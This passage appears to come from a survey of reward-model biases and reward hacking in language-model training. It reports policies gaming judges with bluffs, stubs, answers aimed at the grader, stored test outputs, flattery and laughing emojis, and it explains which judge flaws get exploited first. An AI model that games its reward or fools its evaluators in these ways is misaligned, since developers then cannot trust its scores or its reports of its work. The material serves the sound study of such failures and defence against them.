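Disagreement is noise when raters are careless or unsure. Suppose raters would pick the correct answer in 85% of pairs, but a faulty button reverses 30% of their clicks at random. The correct answer is then recorded as the winner in 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.85, or 64%, of pairs. That is still a majority, so with enough clicks a reward model will learn to score the correct answer higher. If the same raters picked the longer answer 60% of the time, the faulty button would lower that to 54%. This noise weakens every preference in the data, good or bad, and hardly changes which one is strongest.

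Averaging removes it. If α is roughly the reliability of a single rating, a standard formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings:

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

Funniness has an α of .12, so three ratings per joke give a reliability of .29, and twenty give .73. Story originality has an α of .04, so reaching a reliability of .8 would take about a hundred ratings per story, which is expensive but possible. In *We Are Humor Beings* (2015), ten crowd workers rated each of 6,400 illustrated scenes for funniness. When the researchers split the workers into two groups and compared the groups' averages, agreement rose with group size and gradually leveled off. They concluded that ten ratings per scene were enough.

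Averaging ratings over many items also helps. Singh and colleagues tested whether models write worse stories when they receive instructions in pieces. Their volunteers agreed poorly on every quality they rated, but across 50 pairs of stories, the average rating for structure was 0.53 points higher when the model received all its instructions at once, with a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.74.

None of this removes a bias that raters share. If every rater favors longer jokes, collecting more ratings only measures that preference more precisely. The shared bias even raises α, because it makes raters agree more often. Raters can therefore have a high α without judging the right thing, and their average isn't necessarily easy to game when α is low.

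Differences of taste are harder to deal with than noise. Suppose half the raters love puns and half hate them. Each rater is consistent, so collecting more labels won't settle whether puns are good. In the pooled data their preferences cancel out, and the reward model learns to ignore puns. But if both groups also slightly prefer longer jokes, that preference doesn't cancel out, so the reward model learns to reward length and learns nothing about what either group finds funny. In this way, disagreement about a target can make its score easier to game.

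If 60% of raters love puns and 40% hate them, puns will score higher on average and training will produce more of them. The average rating goes up, so this isn't gaming, but 40% of users get worse jokes than before because training on a single score can't teach the model to tell the two groups different jokes.

The student readers' disagreement looks more like taste than noise. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, students compared pairs of stories, one from a model trained for step-by-step reasoning and one from a model without that training. One student chose the reasoning model's story in 36.7% of pairs and another in 80%. Students also appeared to weigh qualities differently, as some students' overall choices followed engagement and authenticity more closely than others' did. For six of the seven students, the overall choice agreed well with the choice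 on at least one individual quality (κ between .47 and .83). The paper argues that random answers would not produce this pattern, but a student who picked a favorite at random and then favored it on every quality would produce it too. Asking each student to judge the same pair twice, some weeks apart, would better test whether the disagreement reflects taste.

An automated judge can hide such a split. The paper also used an ensemble of LLM judges tuned to match average human ratings of the older stories. The ensemble scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of 60 pairs, while the students gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. Across all 120 stories, those with shorter sentences tended to get higher engagement scores from the ensemble, with a correlation of −.70 between sentence length and score. Sentence length can't be the whole explanation, because the ensemble still scored the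 reasoning model's story higher in 19 of 20 pairs where sentence lengths were nearly equal. Whatever drove the scores, a policy trained on them would receive a consistent signal on a question that divided the readers.

Spangher and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tested how well one language model could pass its understanding of a quality on to another. Of 1,270 qualities, 65 reached a ceiling that larger models did not exceed. People agreed moderately or well on 28 of the 37 for which human agreement figures existed. Yet how many laughs a joke gets, with its α of .12, was among the qualities that models could already convey or were getting better at conveying. So language models can often apply a consistent rule to qualities that people disagree about.

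### How much reward each feature earns

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how a bias competes with the target. Take pairs of answers that differ in one feature only. If raters pick the answer with more of that feature in a share $p$ of pairs, a reward model that fits those choices gives the feature a weight of

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose raters pick the funnier of two jokes 55% of the time and the longer one 60% of the time, while on factual questions they pick the correct answer 85% of the time and the longer one 60% of the time. The last column shows how many comparisons are needed for each preference to be two standard errors above 50%.

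| Feature | Share of pairs won | Learned weight | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnier | 55% | 0.20 | 400 |
| Longer | 60% | 0.41 | 100 |
| Correct | 85% | 1.73 | 8 |

Length adds twice as much reward as funniness for jokes, but only about a quarter as much as correctness for factual questions. The raters' bias toward length is the same in both cases, and only their ability to recognize the target differs. Low agreement about funniness matters here because it reflects how little funniness influences the raters' choices compared with length.

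The last column shows an indirect effect of noise. With 200 comparisons, the preference for length would be clear, but the preference for funniness could still be due to chance. A reward model trained on too few labels may therefore learn the bias before the target. More labels fix this but don't change the two-to-one ratio.

Training then magnifies the ratio. With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the best possible policy is

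$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

With τ = 0.1, the odds of a funnier joke over an otherwise similar one rise by a factor of about 7, and those of a longer joke by about 58. Doubling a weight squares its effect on the odds. Length is also easier to supply, since a model can add a sentence to any joke but can't always make it funnier.

The four-to-one ratio protects correctness but does little to keep answers short. Once all of a policy's answers to a question are correct, only length can still raise the score, so a factual target that human raters score can still produce padded answers. A rule that compares the final answer with a stored one gives length no weight, which is an advantage of checkable targets over the opinions of even the best experts.

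### Length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

The percentages in that example are invented. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured real ones for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement with the user. To get pairs of answers that differed in little besides one feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so both versions were rewrites. In a pair testing jargon, one version might say that exercise lowers blood pressure, and the other that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

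Each feature had 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the features, and the authors judged those for vagueness because the questions required knowledge of language research. Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored the same pairs.

People preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, but the reward models gave it the higher score in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models contradicted the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is about what chance would produce. The reward models favored lists even more often, in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked them about as much, and the two disagreed on only 12.6%.

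Reward models and LLM judges responded differently to flattery. People chose the flattering version in about half of the pairs, reward models chose it slightly less often, and LLM judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85%. Whether training on such scores makes models sycophantic is a separate question, but a developer who replaces a reward model with an LLM judge may be exchanging one bias for another.

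These results complicate the length example, in which raters liked longer answers. The people in this experiment mostly disliked padding when it was the only difference between answers. In ordinary training data, longer answers often contain more information, and the reward models had apparently learned to reward the length itself. This bias is a difference between the automated score and human judgments.

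To see where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. Annotators had chosen a list over an answer that wasn't one 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. The formula above turns these shares into weights of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon, though other differences between the answers contribute to both. The weight for jargon is close to the invented weight for funniness.

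A slight preference in the data can become a consistent one in the reward model. If annotators choose jargon 54.4% of the time and the reward model learns a weight of 0.18 for it, the model will score the jargon-filled answer higher whenever two answers are otherwise equal. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer however small the margin, so it picks jargon in all of these cases, although annotators reject it in nearly half. Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature correlated at +.36 with the reward model's choices and at −.12 with people's.

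The human judgments in this comparison are less reliable for some features than for others. After dropping ties and three-way splits, the researchers scored a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as ⅔, so the lowest possible agreement was 67%. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness but only 71.9% for length, which means that only about one length verdict in six was unanimous. The 26-point difference between people and reward models on length is probably too large to be due to which raters happened to vote, but the verdicts on individual pairs are much less certain.

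The team then tried to correct the reward models. They added one of the biases to rejected answers from the training data, then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 new examples in which the biased answer was marked as the worse one. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length it fell by 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. It rose by about 4 points for lists and flattery, which the reward models hadn't overrated to begin with. Scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same. But the team tested only how the reward models scored fixed pairs and did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

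### What became of the length problem

Length was the first of these biases to attract wide attention. By 2024, researchers had shown that reward models and the policies trained on them favored long answers, and that annotators' choices in common datasets correlated with length. Leaderboards changed their scoring in response. AlpacaEval, which has a language model compare chatbots' answers, introduced a win rate that adjusts for length, and Chatbot Arena, where the public votes, began to control for style.

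That work is now mostly out of date, because developers have changed their training data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues report in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that the length bias has reversed in some leading reward models. The developers of these models had balanced the data to discourage long answers, and the models are now less likely to prefer a correct but wordy math solution to a short wrong one. Human annotators don't necessarily share either bias. The professionals in Motwani and colleagues' experiment showed no significant preference for longer or shorter stories.

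The length-adjusted win rate is still in use, and Lamparth and colleagues used it to test a published method for removing the link between length and reward after a reward model has been trained. Across all answers to all the AlpacaEval requests, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from .316 to .037. But best-of-n compares answers to the same request, and within requests, all four leading reward models they tested now favored shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favored longer or shorter answers before. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five reward models tested ended up favoring longer answers, and with one of them, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points. The length-adjusted win rate got worse in two cases and better in two others.

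### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that this problem is general. Removing one feature from the reward leaves the others in place, so a policy may then improve its score through a different flaw. They call this reward bias substitution.

Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, against an 8-billion-parameter reward model for 600 steps of GRPO. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens (words or parts of words) from each answer's reward. They ran each setting four times with different random seeds, for twelve runs in all.

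| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

In the third row, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither accuracy on a multiple-choice test nor sycophancy changed by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. The paper's explanation is that caveats take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to score confident answers highly.

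The drop in trivia accuracy is large, but the evidence that one bias replaced another is weaker. Expressed confidence rose by only four points, and the answers may have lost both caveats and useful reasoning because they were a sixth shorter, not because the policy began exploiting a different flaw in the reward model. The experiment also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one crude correction. It shows that a length penalty can do harm that a check on length would miss, but not how often this happens.

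The theoretical part of the paper explains when to expect it. In its simplest case, the proxy adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weight, while only quality counts. If these features are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, removing length from the proxy changes the average of any other feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length}, j)}{\tau}.$$

If the policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, the covariance is negative and confidence rises. If its longer answers tend to be better, quality falls. Both covariances describe the answers that this policy writes, so a benchmark built from other answers can't measure them. The paper proves this by constructing four starting policies that share one reward model and one correction. Every test on a fixed set of answers gives identical results for all four, even a test that uses the true quality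 of each answer. After training, two of the policies improve and two get worse. In each pair, confidence changes for one policy but not the other.

Real answers do contain such correlations. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. According to the formula, a length penalty could therefore make a model more sycophantic, though the twelve training runs showed no clear sign of this.

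The paper also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though two of them did so only in the paper's own tests. Another twelve reported that trained or selected answers had improved, but didn't report enough about other biases to rule out a substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure how the correction affected the resulting policy's quality. To close this gap, Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n or a short training run with the corrected reward model, on at least two different starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality.

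Such a test needs a gold score, which is harder to get for soft targets. The researchers noticed the damage because trivia questions have right answers, which made the drop from 56% to 41% obvious. If the same penalty had made a model's jokes shorter and worse, they would have needed a new panel of human raters to detect it, and the panel would have had to be large because people often disagree about what is funny.

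## Which flaw in a judge gets exploited first

Most judges have several flaws. Which of them a policy exploits depends on the policy as well as the judge, because reinforcement learning scores only the answers the policy writes. For example, a judge might give full marks to an answer of one punctuation mark, but that flaw does no harm until a policy produces such an answer.

Training mostly reinforces what a model already does. In the runs *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

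In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare an action can be before training misses it. They trained small models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. When the models' original training data showed this switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When the data showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. The switch even became rarer, because the key kept earning rewards.

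The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch. With about 10 such groups, a run had a one-in-ten chance of learning it, with 35 an even chance, and with 80 a nine-in-ten chance. The same should hold for a bad answer that a judge accepts, so even a rare flaw could be exploited. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had appeared in only 1 in 232 decisions. Habits also spread from one situation to another. One model never tried the alternative tool on a certain obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

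### Propensity times false-positive rate

A flaw's *propensity* is the share of the starting policy's answers that have it. Its *exposure* is its propensity times the judge's false-positive rate for answers with that flaw. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the number of these flawed answers the judge will reward in each step, at least at the start.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. Of these, 4% are bluffs, which declare the answer correct without giving one, and the judge accepts 60% of them. Another 1% are stubs, which start a line of reasoning and then stop, and the judge accepts 90% of them.

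$$256 \times 0.04 \times 0.6 = 6.1 \text{ rewarded bluffs} \qquad 256 \times 0.01 \times 0.9 = 2.3 \text{ rewarded stubs}$$

If a habit takes hold after about 300 rewards and these rates stay constant, bluffing takes hold after 49 steps and stubs after 130. A developer who tested only the judge, however, would worry more about stubs.

### The Columbia study

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin of Columbia University tested this account. They started from a puzzling result in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), in which Huang, Zeng and colleagues used language models to check mathematical answers against stored ones. Fine-tuning one of these judges made it more accurate, but after about 450 training iterations the policy began to fool it with single symbols and gibberish. The policy never exploited the original model, even though that model was less accurate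 and accepted single symbols on about 24% of problems.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of degenerate answer, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues' list. Some were symbols or random characters, some were assertions of correctness without any working, and others were written as instructions to the grader. To measure false-positive rates, they gave each judge an example of each kind on 471 problems. To measure propensity, they sampled the starting policy 4,000 times on each set of training problems.

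Only 19 of the untouched policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds of degenerate answer, so the researchers seeded the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by degenerate ones. Each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these rates rotated across three starting policies so that every flaw appeared at every rate. The researchers could then vary how often a policy produced a flaw while keeping the judge the same.

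Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each, with 256 answers per step. Four judges each graded six runs, three on hard problems and three on easy ones. Three more judges each graded three runs on hard problems. The remaining three runs were controls that used a policy with no seeded flaws. A flaw counted as exploited when accepted wrong answers of the matching kind rose by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

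In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs it had neither. The number of steps a flaw needed to take hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. No flaw that started with fewer than 1.9 expected rewards per step took hold.

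These results help explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. The fine-tuned judge accepted a single symbol as an answer on 63% of problems, while the original model it was tuned from did so on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited, as it was for the LLM judges of creative writing that Raychev and colleagues compared.

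### Ten predictions made in advance

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. In four of them, a rule rejected one kind of degenerate answer, as if a developer had patched that flaw. The other six started from policies with only two seeded flaws, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that one flaw was more common and the judge accepted the other more often.

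| Runs with exploitation | Highest exposure was right | Highest false-positive rate was right | Highest propensity was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 runs with one flaw blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two seeded flaws | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In four of the six two-flaw runs, the policy first exploited the more common flaw, which appeared 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other, even though the judge accepted it less often. In the remaining two, it first exploited the rarer flaw, which the judge accepted three times as often as the other. All six flaws took hold in the first half of the predicted range of steps. Blocking the flaw with the highest false-positive rate didn't change which flaw the policy exploited first. Blocking the flaw it had exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and the policy then exploited another flaw.

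Exposure predicts only which flaw gets exploited first. In three of the two-flaw runs, the other flaw took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by the end. Across all the study's runs, a later flaw replaced an earlier one in six, and each time the judge accepted the later flaw more often than the one it replaced.

This happens because GRPO compares outputs within a group. Once bluffs fill most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches 60%, so another bluff earns nothing extra on average. A stub, accepted 90% of the time, still beats that average if the policy writes any. A high false-positive rate can therefore matter late in training even if it doesn't determine which flaw is exploited first. In one run, though, the flaw that the judge accepted more often had disappeared from the outputs by then, and the first flaw stayed dominant.

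The evidence is narrow because the 12 main runs with exploitation share three starting policies, and the flaws were planted. None of the three control runs showed any exploitation within 300 steps. A fourth unseeded run, against the judge that Huang and colleagues' policy had fooled, produced 5 degenerate answers in 76,800. Their policy was also unseeded but larger, with 7 billion parameters, and it needed about 450 iterations, so a 300-step run may have been too short. The study shows which existing habit training amplifies first, but it provides much less evidence about where such habits come from.

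### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues sorted problems by how often the original policy solved them in eight attempts. It solved the hard ones once or twice and the easy ones five to seven times. In each of twelve pairs of runs, one run used the hard set and the other used the easy set, with everything else the same. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a flaw on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

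The reason lies in how much an accepted answer is worth. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\hat{A} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

When the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. When it accepts six, each gets 0.54. Early in training, the judges that policies could fool accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted bad answer therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. Even if advantages were not divided by the spread, it would still have received about twice as much.

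Training also favors answers that exploit a flaw, on average, only if the judge accepts them more often than the policy's other answers. The judge accepts 60% of bluffs, which is far above the average acceptance rate on hard problems but slightly below it on easy ones. Training therefore discourages bluffs on easy problems, even though the judge's flaw is unchanged. This explains why answers exploiting some flaws stayed rare on easy problems despite exposures of up to 9.4 expected rewards per step. A score that subtracts the average acceptance rate separated exploited from unexploited flaws better than exposure did, though Lyu and colleagues treated it as a secondary analysis. Their hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

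Experiments with programming tasks support the same conclusion. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, analyzed 325 training runs and found that giving a policy easy problems first led to widespread cheating sooner than many other orders did. They suggest this happens because the hard problems come late in training, when few correct answers compete with the cheating.

Their results also show that starting frequency is a limited predictor. Policies that cheated more often at the start did not always reach widespread cheating sooner, because the learning rate, the order of problems and the number of answers per problem also mattered. In one setting, most programs that passed only the visible example tests were at first ordinary wrong solutions, but the much rarer programs that stored the expected outputs eventually dominated. This resembles the later takeovers in the Columbia study,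 since stored outputs pass the examples every time, while wrong solutions pass them only by luck.

### From common habits to early exploitation

Lyu and colleagues tested only mathematics, so applying this to soft targets is an inference. Language models already often write long answers, flattering remarks and ornate phrasing, and some reward models and LLM judges overrate length or flattery. Tampering with a software test is rare at first, and policies may take many training steps to learn it. If a judge overrates a common habit and a rare trick equally, the habit should spread first.

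GRPO can reward a common exploit far more often than a rare one. Suppose a policy flatters the user in half of its answers and tampers with a test in one answer per thousand. About 99% of groups of eight will contain both flattering and plain answers, so GRPO can reward flattery in almost every group. Only 0.8% of groups will contain any tampering. With 32 groups per step, GRPO would have a chance to reward tampering about once every four steps. Being common stops helping when every answer in a group flatters equally, because flattery then gives no answer an advantage over the others. The policy can then gain from flattery only by flattering more.

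Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on open-ended tasks in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a half-point bonus for one chosen feature to the scores of an LLM judge that graded answers against rubrics. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to follow instructions or answer health questions. Because every feature earned the same bonus, differences in how soon the policy exploited each one had to come mainly from the policy and the task.

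| Feature that earned the bonus | Health questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closing | step 68 | never |
| Particular words or phrases | step 91 | step 116 |
| Rigid three-part format | never | step 301 |
| Praise of its own answer | step 460 | step 478 |

The researchers think the two cases never occurred because a policy seldom ends an instruction-following task with good wishes or answers a medical question in a rigid format. The policy produced self-praise 95% of the time when asked, so inability doesn't explain why self-praise appeared late.

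However, they didn't compare these times with how often the policy showed each feature before training. They measured whether a feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise had roughly half the odds of appearing in a successful answer as in an unsuccessful one, while polite closings in health answers were about equally likely in both. Features that accompanied success more often generally spread sooner, though there are only six cases and the order isn't perfect. This explanation differs from exposure, but it also suggests that soft targets will be gamed early, because a warm tone or a well-turned phrase often accompanies a good answer.

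Difficulty may make the problem worse. When a policy rarely writes a funnier joke, much as when it rarely solves a mathematics problem, a bonus for length is more likely to decide the ranking. No experiment here tested this with jokes, and a reward model's graded scores behave differently from the verdicts of a judge that only accepts or rejects.

Developers could check for such flaws before training, as Lyu and colleagues did with a sample about 5% the size of a full run. In mathematics, a rule can identify the wrong answers that a judge accepts, but for flattery, people would first have to decide which compliments were undeserved.

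## Humor and playfulness

Developers have tried to score humor by measuring surprise, predicting laughter, asking another language model, and learning from human votes. Models have gamed several of these scores during training. In other experiments, neither the score nor the jokes changed much, which shows a weak signal rather than gaming, because gaming requires the score to rise.

### Why funniness is hard to score

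A joke sets up an expectation, breaks it, and still makes sense in a way the listener hadn't considered. Surprise alone is easy to measure, because a language model gives unusual words a low probability. Checking that the surprise makes sense is much harder, because this often depends on knowledge that isn't in the joke. *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back. Voters in the New Yorker's caption contest rated "Pachydermatologists" above "I prefer it to the spray," but a reward model trained on such ratings scored the spray caption higher. "Pachydermatologists" only works if the reader sees the hunters as parasites on the mammoth's skin.

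Funniness also depends on the audience. People often disagree about how funny a joke is, and groups have different tastes. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained models to predict which of two jokes people would prefer. A model trained on Reddit votes picked the preferred joke in 83% of Reddit pairs, but in only 51% and 52% of pairs from two other groups of raters, hardly better than chance.

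Jokes also become less funny with repetition. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite a 2023 test in which over 90% of 1,008 jokes from an early version of ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25. Each may be funny the first time, but a reward model usually scores one answer at a time, so the hundredth telling gets the same score as the first. Arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because 824 is the right answer to 348 + 476 every time.

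### Scoring surprise and laughter

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried to train a model to be good-humored in ordinary conversation. The policy, an open model with 30 billion parameters, talked with a partner model about an office task, such as sorting a supply closet. On some turns the partner teased, joked or complained, which gave the policy an opening for humor without asking for it.

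Larson first tested a score for surprise. One model predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist. A second model turned both predictions and the real reply into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A reply passed if it was far from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with a twist. To check the score, Larson randomly shuffled the words of real replies. The score passed 13 of 50 shuffled replies and 12 of 50 witty ones, so it did not distinguish wit from nonsense. A filter for fluent language separated the real text from the shuffled text perfectly. But a reward that combined the score and the filter also rejected some witty replies and failed further checks, so Larson used neither in training.

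The score that Larson did use predicts laughter. After each of the policy's replies, an audience model continues the conversation as the other participant. If $L$ is the natural logarithm of the probability that this response begins with laughter, the policy's reply scores

$$t = \max\left(0,\ 1 + \frac{L}{18.4}\right).$$

The humor score $T$ is the average of $t$ over all the policy's replies. It is 1 if laughter is certain after every reply, and 0 if the probability of laughter never exceeds about one in a hundred million.

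Adding "Haha!" to the policy's reply raised $L$ by an average of 6.36 nats across 500 stored conversations, equivalent to multiplying the probability of laughter by about 580. Adding a laughing emoji raised it by 5.75 nats. When the partner had just laughed, leaving that laughter in the transcript also raised the policy's score for the turn by 0.10, so the policy could earn credit for having a partner who laughed easily.

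As a fix, Larson deleted laughter from both speakers' lines before passing them to the audience model. "Haha!" and eight other cues then added almost nothing, but four cues that the filter missed, including "xD", still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats.

All of these exploits were controlled probes in which Larson inserted the cues. The trained policy did not discover them. Even the four cues that still worked each appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the policy's replies.

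Training itself produced little humor. Larson judged each run by a composite score,

$$C = F(1-S)(1+0.5T)B,$$

where $F$ is the share of replies that stay on topic and $S$ measures how much the policy repeats itself. $B$ is 0 if any reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise. The last of three runs raised $C$ by 0.0903 but $T$ by only 0.0092, short of the 0.015 that Larson had set as a target in advance. Two repeat evaluations on new conversations gave humor gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086, also below the target.

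According to the formula, a rise of 0.0092 in $T$ adds only about 0.003 to $C$. About two thirds of the gain came from a drop in the number of conversations that scored zero, from 184 to 110 per 1,000. The policy had mostly learned to avoid breaking the other rules. A developer who looked only at the composite would have thought the humor training had worked well.

Noise may be part of the reason. When the audience model scored the same conversation twice in a row, $L$ was identical in 81% of cases, but the other differences were large enough to make the overall standard deviation 1.19 nats. The target of 0.015 corresponds to only 0.28 nats. New settings in the last run made repeated scores far more consistent, but only when the model scored conversations one at a time. In an earlier run, Larson gave humor the largest weight in the reward, and $T$ rose by a statistically insignificant 0.0032.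 When Larson removed both speakers' laughter and scored the same conversations again, the gain was 0.0001.

No human rated the trained model's conversations, so the 0.0092 is only a change in predicted laughter. Larson's probes show that a policy could game this score, but the training runs show a weak signal.

### Flaws that training found

In a less formal project, the policy did find the laughter cue. *jokegen2-1t-rl* is a joke-writing version of the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. Its developer had a smaller model grade jokes against a rubric for qualities such as specificity and compression. After a few hundred steps, the policy was ending every sentence with a laughing emoji. This is gaming, though the developer published no measurements. The developer then added a rule giving zero to any joke that signaled laughter, hedged or commented on itself. The policy had first learned from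 tweets and TikTok transcripts, among other sources, so it may already have used laughing emojis fairly often. If so, their exposure was high from the start.

Larson also cites an informal 2025 experiment that trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on GPT-4.1's opinion of its jokes. The experimenter tried three scoring prompts:

| What the prompt asked GPT-4.1 to score | What Qwen learned to write |
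|---|---|
| How funny the joke is, from 1 to 5 | Well-known jokes, over and over |
| Several qualities, with a large weight on originality | Absurd scenes, often with a "bonus joke" at the end |
| Funniness only, taking originality into account | More absurdity, including jokes about people whom the devil scams |

The first prompt had no penalty for repetition, so old jokes were a safe choice. With the second and third prompts, GPT-4.1's scores rose steadily during training. The top jokes under the third prompt scored 9 out of 10, but the experimenter didn't find them nearly that funny. This looks like gaming, but the only gold score is one person's taste, though a few readers agreed.

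One of those readers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a winning joke. Claude gave it 6 out of 10 but could not explain it coherently. When the reader asked again, adding that some of the jokes would be bad and that Claude should be completely honest, it gave the joke 3 out of 10, with accurate criticism. Another reader tried something similar and still got a 7. A judge's opinion of a joke can therefore depend heavily on how the developer asks for it.

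### From no change to collapse

Lange's thesis offers better evidence because it used a reward model trained on human ratings and tested the results on people. Lange first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on highly rated captions from the New Yorker contest, then used GRPO to raise the scores its captions received from the reward model. Some runs used a second reward, either alongside the first or in its place, that favored captions that were surprising but still relevant to the cartoon.

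The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. At a low rate, the policy barely changed, and for over 70% of cartoons it wrote the same caption as before GRPO. A bug in the training code was unlikely to be the cause, because the same code raised a test reward for captions of at least five characters by 26%.

At higher rates, the policy collapsed and gave all 44 test cartoons the same caption, where before it had written a different one for each. One policy wrote only "sorry", another wrote "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle", and a third produced only blank space. When Lange trained on the humor reward alone, the average score rose from 0.85 to 1.09 as the captions became worthless, which is clear gaming even without a panel of raters to confirm it.

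Policies trained with the reward for surprise and relevance collapsed at a tenth of the learning rate needed to cause collapse with the humor reward alone, though Lange had hoped the added reward would prevent it. The result resembles Larson's shuffled replies, since meaningless text is also surprising.

The reward model's mistakes were visible before training. It picked the caption that people preferred in only about 65% of pairs. It also gave low scores to captions containing an @ sign, which usually came from the contestant's name or tag. Removing the sign and the text after it raised the average score by 0.38, or about 0.7 standard deviations. The reward model's training data contained only captions that people had submitted, so it probably included nothing like a page of blank space. Lange added such examples with a score of zero. The new reward model recognized the artificial examples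 almost perfectly, but it still scored "sorry" above natural captions and became worse at ranking human-written captions.

Lange then asked 46 people to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, which gave 920 rankings. The GRPO captions came from a policy trained at the low learning rate.

| Source of the caption | Share of rankings in which it came first |
|---|---|
| A contestant | 66.4% |
| The model before GRPO | 18.9% |
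| The model after GRPO | 14.7% |

People preferred the model's captions from before GRPO to those from after it in 51.8% of direct comparisons, which is not a significant difference. So training at the low rate shows only a weak signal.

People preferred the contestants' captions to the GRPO captions in 78.9% of rankings, whereas the reward model had scored the GRPO captions above contestants' captions about 60% of the time. Part of that difference arises because the contestants' captions that people saw all came from the top tenth. Even so, the reward model overrated the GRPO captions before any collapse.

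The same reward model produced no visible change in one setting and complete collapse in another. A developer who trained only at the low rate might have concluded that the score was useless but harmless. This also limits what Larson's results show, because each run lasted only 200 steps.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

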